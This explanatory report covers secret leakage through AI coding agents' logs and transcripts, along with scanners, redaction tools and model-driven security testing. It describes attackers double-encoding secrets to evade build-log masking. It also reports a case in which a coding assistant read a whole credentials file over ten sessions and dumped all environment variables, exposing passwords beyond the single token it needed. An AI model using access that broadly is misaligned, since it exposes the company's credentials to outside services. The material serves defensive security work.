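A script runs the same checks in the same order every time, so it suits the six checks above and can run after every change to the sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which uses scripted probes to look for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. Corvic also used a fixed list of probes to test its vault. A script is cheap and unlikely to attack an outside party's system, but it finds only the routes its author thought of.

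AISI compared three ways of using models to search for unknown flaws. In the first, staff asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code. This took almost no preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of those flaws were harmless in practice or already covered by other parts of the system. The most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, which took more human time than either of the other methods.

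In the second method, an autonomous agent attacked the staging environment. In the third, a security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed the most promising leads by hand. Both methods uncovered the misconfiguration behind the five-step attack, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. The exercise lasted two weeks and cost less than £1,000 in model usage, excluding staff time. No team worked without models for comparison, so the exercise can't show how much the models added to human skill.

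| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted probes | Repeatable after every change | Find only what their author expected |
| Model reviewing source code | Quick to start, with many leads | Many false or exaggerated reports |
| Autonomous model | Finds long, unexpected chains at low cost | May leave the scope |
| Human directing a model | Judgement before each action | Needs a skilled person throughout |

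OpenAI plans to test with its own models, looking for weaknesses across software, supporting services and settings rather than in each system separately. This fits the evidence from July, when agents combined a software flaw in one place with a readable credential in another. OpenAI is starting with its existing teams of human testers and wants to move towards continuous testing by autonomous agents.

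Such a testing agent resembles the hostile agent that the test assumes, because it works inside the network, looks for credentials and can use them. It therefore needs its own narrow credentials and an enforced scope, and staff need to be able to stop it with controls it can't reach. If OpenAI tests only with its own models, they may all miss the same weakness. AISI used several models and found that they had different strengths, which is a good reason to include at least one model from another company.

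## Scanning agent logs and transcripts for secrets (from build logs to December 2026)

An agent can still read a secret if there is no broker or if testers overlooked a file, and the harness usually records what the agent reads. A key that an agent prints once can stay in a transcript for months. Software teams had the same problem earlier with build servers, where scripts use keys and everything they print goes into a log.

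### How build servers mask secrets

A build server runs the jobs in a project's build pipeline. Developers register the keys that the scripts need, so the server can search the output for those exact values. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, masks any registered secret in the output by replacing it with asterisks. GitHub's *About secrets* advises developers to use a special command to mask other sensitive values, such as a token that a script receives while it runs. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists types of secret that the service masks even if nobody registered them, including database connection strings, bearer-token headers and GitHub's own access tokens.

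Masking registered values fails when a script changes the value before printing it. If a developer stores a user name and password together as one structured document, the server looks for the whole document and doesn't mask the password when a script extracts it and prints it alone. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, warns about this case, and GitHub advises against storing structured data as a secret.

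Encoding a secret causes the same problem. Base64, a common way to write data using only 64 ordinary characters, turns "key" into "a2V5". GitHub also looks for common encodings of a registered secret, so it can catch this. But encoding "a2V5" again gives "YTJWNQ==", which contains neither the original nor its first encoding.

### The build-log compromise of March 2025

In March 2025, attackers used double encoding to get secrets past the mask. They had taken over tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Actions add-on that lists the files a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. The attackers changed its code and moved existing version labels to the malicious version, so projects could run it without changing anything themselves.

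The malicious code collected secrets from the build and printed them in the log. heise online's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets* explains that the code encoded them twice with Base64 so that security tools wouldn't recognise and remove them. Anyone could read the logs of public repositories and decode the secrets. The security company StepSecurity, which discovered the attack on 14 March, found no evidence that the code had sent secrets to an outside server. The attackers kept malicious code in a Gist, a page on GitHub for sharing snippets, so an egress allowlist that omitted that address might have stopped the build from downloading it. Once running, the code could leak secrets through the log without any outside connection.

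CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) told organisations to check their use of the add-on between 12 March and midday on 15 March, and to replace every exposed secret immediately. The exposed secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens and private RSA keys. CISA thought an earlier compromise of another add-on, reviewdog/action-setup, might have made the attack possible.

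The build failed to keep an outsider's code away from its secrets. A project that specified an exact, older copy of the add-on instead of a version label would have kept running the harmless code. A build step with no access to secrets would have had none to print. A mask that decoded text repeatedly would have caught this trick, but attackers can transform the secrets in another way, so masking works much better against accidental leaks than against a program written to evade it.

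### Recognising a secret that nobody registered

An agent may come across secrets that nobody has registered, such as an old password in a settings file. A scanner has to recognise these from their form or the text around them.

The simplest way to recognise a secret is by a fixed prefix. Amazon access keys can start with "AKIA", for example, and private key files have a recognisable first line. Scanners match each format with a pattern that specifies the prefix, permitted characters and length. This works well for services with distinctive keys, but not for passwords, which can be any string.

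For strings without a known format, scanners often measure Shannon entropy, which is higher when the characters in a string are more varied and evenly distributed. If pᵢ is the share of the string made up by character i, the entropy in bits per character is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the string "a7f3a7k9", the characters "a" and "7" each appear twice, so each has a share of 1/4. The other four characters each have a share of 1/8.

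H = 2 × (1/4 × 2) + 4 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.5 bits

The word "password" repeats only the letter "s", so its entropy is 2.75 bits, higher than that of the random-looking string. Entropy is not very informative for strings this short, and scanners usually apply it only to longer ones. It also can't distinguish a key from other random-looking text, such as the long identifiers Git gives to saved changes.

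A checksum gives stronger evidence. Some issuers calculate the last few characters of a token from the rest, so a scanner can repeat the calculation offline and reject a string that doesn't fit. GitHub's access tokens have a 32-bit checksum, which a random string with the right prefix and length would match less than once in four billion tries. But a matching checksum doesn't show whether the token still works.

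A scanner can check whether a string is a real key by trying it with the service that would have issued it. TruffleHog, a widely used open-source scanner, can do this. A successful login confirms that the key is real, but a failed one may only mean that the key has expired or that the scanner can't reach the service. The check also needs network access and uses the credential, so the operator should choose a harmless request and make sure it goes to the right service.

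Language models can also use the surrounding text to judge whether a suspected secret is real. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of model-based agents that first checks the string for placeholder words and format errors, then reads the text around it for signs that it is only an example. If the result is still unclear, the system looks for places where the project uses the string. A private key that the payment code loads is more likely to be real than one that only a tutorial mentions.

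### What recent tests measured

Precision is the share of the items a scanner flags that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. A scanner that flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision.

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested TruffleHog, another popular scanner, Gitleaks, and Mishra's own GitHub Autopilot on 400 generated credentials of ten types. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners, including Gorijala's own, on 194 credentials that one organisation's web applications had sent to browsers. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small language model that finds personal data and secrets. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CredData, a collection of code files with labelled credentials.

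| Detector | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Mishra's generated credentials | 100% | 80% or 90%, depending on how Mishra generated them |
| TruffleHog, without live checks | Mishra's generated credentials | 100% | 60% |
| GitHub Autopilot | Mishra's generated credentials | About 96% | 100% |
| Best scanner made for source code | Gorijala's web credentials | Not compared here | 36.6% |
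| Gorijala's own scanner | Gorijala's web credentials | About 86% | 77.8% |
| Privacy Filter | CredData | 75% | 96.5% |
| Argus | 97 code projects | 96.4% | 94.6% |

The test material differed too much to rank the rows. Even within Mishra's test, the differences in recall could be due to chance. Each scanner found either all 40 examples of a credential type or none, so the sample was effectively ten types rather than 400 credentials. Mishra therefore declined to rank the scanners, although the raw numbers favoured Mishra's own.

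Gitleaks missed six of the nine credential types it normally detects when the key was followed by a comma, closing bracket or ampersand, because its patterns accept only certain characters there. Agents' transcripts often contain lists and web addresses, where these characters are common. TruffleHog didn't have this problem, but it detected an Amazon access key only when the matching secret key was in the same file. This suggests that scanning a log one line at a time could miss pairs split across lines.

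GitHub Autopilot missed SendGrid keys that ended in a hyphen, about one in 64 if the last character is random. Mishra's first fix caught those keys but made the scanner miss others that were followed by a hyphen. Mishra found this only by running another test, which is a good reason to retest a scanner whenever its rules change.

In Gorijala's test, all nine scanners missed 27 of the 194 credentials (13.9%), which only manual analysis found. Scanners designed for source code also missed every credential that an application stored encrypted and then decrypted in the browser. The material came from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Even so, the test shows that a company can't assume several scanners will find every credential.

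Privacy Filter had high recall on code but did worse when there was little context. In a separate test on artificial sentences, it found 71% of secrets when a description such as "my password is" came first, 42% when the description came afterwards and 36% when there was no description, which is how commands often print values. Its CredData scores count correctly labelled tokens rather than whole secrets, and it scored lower when de Bourcy and colleagues required it to mark exactly where each secret started and ended. A program that relied on it could therefore leave part of a key visible.

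### Eighteen secrets among a thousand false alarms

Suppose a company scans a million log lines, 20 of which contain a secret. The scanner has 90% recall and raises one false alarm per thousand harmless lines. It finds 18 of the secrets and raises about 1,000 false alarms:

precision = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

This is the base-rate problem. Secrets are so rare in the log that even a small error rate on harmless lines produces far more false alarms than real ones. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 17 hours to find the 18 real ones.

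Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, while improving recall hardly helps. Mishra also ran the three scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects and measured 0.208 false alarms per thousand lines for Gitleaks, 0.233 for TruffleHog and 0.034 for GitHub Autopilot. The table applies two of these rates to the imaginary log.

| Scanner | Real secrets found | False alarms | Precision |
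|---|---|---|---|
| The original scanner | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Same scanner with perfect recall | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% recall, 0.208 false alarms per thousand lines | 18 | 208 | 8% |
| 90% recall, 0.034 false alarms per thousand lines | 18 | 34 | 35% |

These rates come from code, and the rates for logs may be very different. Most of the false alarms from Gitleaks and TruffleHog were in GitHub Autopilot's own repository, which contains fake keys for testing. In the other three projects, Gitleaks raised 12 false alarms, TruffleHog 27 and GitHub Autopilot 10. On Mishra's artificial material, only GitHub Autopilot raised any. A company therefore has to measure the rate on its own logs.

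Test sets can hide the base-rate problem because they contain far more real secrets than ordinary text does. *Argus* used a set in which more than half of the suspected secrets were real. When Wang and colleagues checked 2,000 random TruffleHog alarms from public repositories, fewer than 3.4% were real secrets. *IssueGuard* (2026) describes a collection of 54,148 suspected secrets from bug reports and similar discussions on GitHub, of which 5,881 (11%) were real. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.985 out of 1 for its best model, but exactly half of the test examples were secrets.

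The published scores for Argus imply about two false alarms among roughly 40 harmless strings, or 5%. At the same error rates, Argus would reduce 1,000 TruffleHog alarms that included 34 real secrets to 32 real ones and about 48 false ones, and its precision would fall from 96% to about 40%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on only two errors, but 80 alarms would still be much easier to review than 1,000. The best arrangement for large logs is probably a lightweight pattern scanner followed by a language model and then a live check.

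False alarms matter less if the scanner replaces text automatically, without human review. A thousand unnecessary replacements in a million stored lines may be acceptable. False alarms are more harmful in text that an agent is about to use, because the agent may need one of the removed values.

### How one printed key becomes many copies

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the records of 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026. They found credential-like strings in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 sessions. Many of these may have been harmless, but 208 matches closely fitted the format of a token. These 208 were copies of five tokens, about 42 copies each on average.

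Many leaks come from ordinary debugging. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give agents new abilities, and reports security problems in 520. Statements that print debugging information accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns. In an ordinary program, such a statement might only show a key on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness captures the printed text and passes it to the model.

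*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line contained an API key, so the key ended up in the agent's transcript. A secret in a transcript can then reach several other places.

| Where the copy is | How it gets there | Why it may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | A command prints the secret | The terminal or a saved output file may keep it |
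| Model context | The harness adds the output to the conversation | The harness sends it again on later turns |
| Session log | The harness records what happened | The log lasts longer than the context |
| Traces | A monitoring tool records prompts and tool calls | Another company may host the records |
| Memory | The agent saves notes for later sessions | A later session may read the notes |
| Model provider | The harness sends the context to the model | The provider may retain, log or cache it |

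Removing a secret from the model's context doesn't remove it from the session log. Anthropic deliberately keeps the two separate in Managed Agents. The harness can summarise a long conversation to save space, while the log keeps the original events so that the harness can retrieve them. This preserves useful information, but it also means the harness can bring a key back into the context after it has been dropped.

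An agent's session files on a developer's machine are useful to intruders. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that they can contain credentials, the names of valuable systems and a record of what the user has done on those systems. An intruder can start with these files and may not have to search the whole machine.

### Before the model, before storage or afterwards

A scanner can check text at three points, and each gives different protection.

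| When the scanner runs | Copies it can prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads the text | Context, provider, and any logs, traces or memory made from the cleaned text | A wrong replacement can stop the agent from working |
| Before the harness stores the text | Session log, traces and saved memory | The model and its provider already have the secret |
| After storage | None that already exist | The secret is exposed until somebody acts |

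Scanning text before the model reads it gives the most protection, but the scanner has to be fast and must not stop the agent from finishing its task. Xia and Park's SlotGuard runs on the user's machine, between the agent and the model provider, and replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format. When the agent uses the fake value in a command, SlotGuard substitutes the real one locally and keeps it out of the text sent to the provider.

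Xia and Park tested this on 200 tasks with four models. Without replacements, the agents completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. When a simple filter replaced sensitive values with general labels, every model completed only 2.5%. Labels that showed the type of each value raised this to between 20.5% and 38.5%, and SlotGuard raised it to between 89.5% and 100%. The filters also replaced file paths, which agents need to navigate a project, so hiding only keys would probably cause fewer failures. The tasks were artificial, and Xia and Park note that real company transcripts could be more varied.

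In another test, SlotGuard concealed all 852 planted credentials. Simpler versions leaked 23.5% of them because some secrets were split into parts or embedded in other text, which SlotGuard catches by keeping a record of related values during a session. SlotGuard took about 14 microseconds to clean a typical turn. An optional language model that looks for sensitive names took about 742 milliseconds, so SlotGuard doesn't depend on it for every turn.

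SlotGuard protects secrets from the model provider, but it assumes that the user's machine and tools are trustworthy. It doesn't stop a hijacked agent from running a script that opens a key file and sends it elsewhere. A credential broker or a network limit has to prevent that.

Prismor's *TrapDoor* describes a smaller tool that works in a similar way, using a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each command. The model writes a placeholder, and the hook replaces it with the real secret on the user's machine. A filter then replaces any copy of the secret in the command's output before the text reaches the model or the log. Prismor reports no leaks over several commands in normal use. But the filter looks for the secret itself, so it would probably miss an encoded copy of the kind the attackers' script printed in 2025.

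Soei, which Khan and K S designed to record agents' work, leaves out prompts, messages, commands and tool output by default. Before storing the remaining text, it scans for credentials and replaces them with labels that show their type. In a test on 45 sessions, its log contained no text that matched a credential pattern. Leaving out most of the content probably accounts for much of this result, and a pattern search can't find secrets in formats it doesn't cover.

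Soei has another reason to scan records before storing them: removing a secret later would register as tampering. Each record contains a code calculated from the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the codes after it. Any company that wants a tamper-evident log therefore has to keep secrets out from the start.

Scanning logs after they are stored is still useful because it leaves time for slower detectors and live checks. A company can search old logs again when its scanner is updated to detect a new key format. It can test the scanner by planting canary credentials in known places and checking whether the scanner finds them. Scanning old logs can also help the company identify which keys to cancel, though it won't protect a secret that has already leaked.

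### Holding back streamed text

Models and commands often output text in small pieces, so a secret can be split across two of them. If a 40-character key arrives as 25 characters and then 15, a scanner that checks each piece separately will miss it, and the first piece may already be on a screen or in a log by the time the second arrives.

The scanner therefore has to hold back the end of each piece until it has read what follows. If the longest registered secret has L characters, holding back the last L − 1 is always enough to catch an exact match. For a 40-character key, that means 39 characters. A more careful scanner can hold back only an ending that could be the start of a secret. If a piece ends in "AKI", for example, it holds those letters until the next character arrives, in case that character is another "A".

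The scanner has to hold text back longer to catch unregistered secrets. It may be unable to determine a token's length until it reaches a space or another character that can't belong to the token. Some patterns also have to check the character after the key, as Mishra's test of Gitleaks showed. A private key can fill many lines, so the scanner should withhold everything after the opening line until it reaches the end of the key or a size limit.

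Language-model detectors may also have to wait for later text. Each layer of Privacy Filter can look at 128 tokens on either side of a word. An operator who used it on text as it arrived would have to delay the text or let the filter classify words without seeing what follows. The delay is usually a minor nuisance for a person reading along, and it doesn't matter for a log that nobody is waiting to read.

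### Markers that keep a log readable

If a scanner replaces every secret with the same word, a person reading the log can't tell whether two services received the same key or different ones. Consistent markers solve this by giving each secret its own label, such as SECRET_1, and reusing it wherever that secret appears. An engineer can then see that SECRET_1 worked at the start of a session and failed an hour later, without seeing the secret itself.

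Privacy Filter can replace each item it finds with a marker that names the item's category, such as a private person or a phone number, or it can use the same general label for every item. Neither style distinguishes one secret from another, but Privacy Filter can also report the position of each item, so a surrounding program could number them.

The program that creates the labels shouldn't use an ordinary hash of the secret. Anyone could hash a list of common passwords and compare the results. SlotGuard avoids this for paths and names by using a keyed hash:

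marker = HMACₖ(type, value)

Here k is a random key that SlotGuard creates for each session. Within a session, the same value always gives the same marker, but someone without k can't test guesses about the value. The same method would work for secrets in a log.

A new key for each session also protects privacy by preventing outsiders from linking markers across sessions, but it makes it harder for a security team to see that one password has leaked in several sessions. The team could keep a separate list made with its own long-term key, as long as it stored that key away from the logs. If a marker includes the secret's type, a reader can still learn that an agent had, for example, a database password, and the surrounding text may show which database.

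### Ten sessions in three weeks

A case published in November 2026 shows how the same leak can happen repeatedly. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the security company NordLayer found it with AI Scout, its tool for monitoring AI use.

A quality engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a company's software. The project's written instructions were for the assistant to get a GitLab access token from a settings file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business data service. The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

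In one session, the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the settings file. It printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords and tokens. It then reported that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

The assistant followed the project's instructions, and no attacker was involved. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika explained that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so a warning in one session might not affect the next. The instructions and the file together were the lasting cause. Putting the GitLab token in its own file would have kept the other credentials out of the 10 routine reads. A broker could have supplied the token without showing it to the assistant. A scanner between the tool output and the model could have hidden the passwords it recognised, including those among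 the environment variables.

NordLayer sells the tool that found the leak, and TechRadar doesn't name the company or report that anyone misused the credentials. The case still shows why a company needs to count leaks across sessions, since the leak would have looked like a single mistake in the log of any one session.

### Why an exposed secret has to be cancelled

Revoking a leaked secret is the reliable remedy because it makes every copy useless at once. A scanner can redact the secret in one log, but not in copies that have already reached a model provider, a monitoring service or a stranger. Similarly, deleting the logs after the build-log compromise couldn't protect against anyone who had already copied them, though it could stop new readers.

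Companies are often slow to deal with leaked secrets. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a 2025 Verizon report in which the median time to do so was 94 days for secrets in public repositories. Attackers may find and use such a secret within minutes. A secret in a private transcript is harder to reach, but the company may not know who has read the transcript or where else the text went.

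An alarm should therefore start a set procedure. Where it is safe, the team can test whether the key works, which can rule out many false alarms. The team must then find out which programs use the key before replacing it. Help Net Security advises dealing first with working keys that open production systems, sensitive data or privileged accounts, and automating as much of the process as possible. Waiting for a weekly maintenance period gives an attacker days to use the key.

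If the scanner's reports include the full secret, they become another place to steal it from. A report can instead give the secret's location, its type and a keyed hash of it, which is enough for the team to find the secret and recognise other copies.

The team also has to fix whatever exposed the secret. If the company in NordLayer's case had changed its passwords after the first session but put the new ones in the same file, the assistant would have sent those out in the second session.
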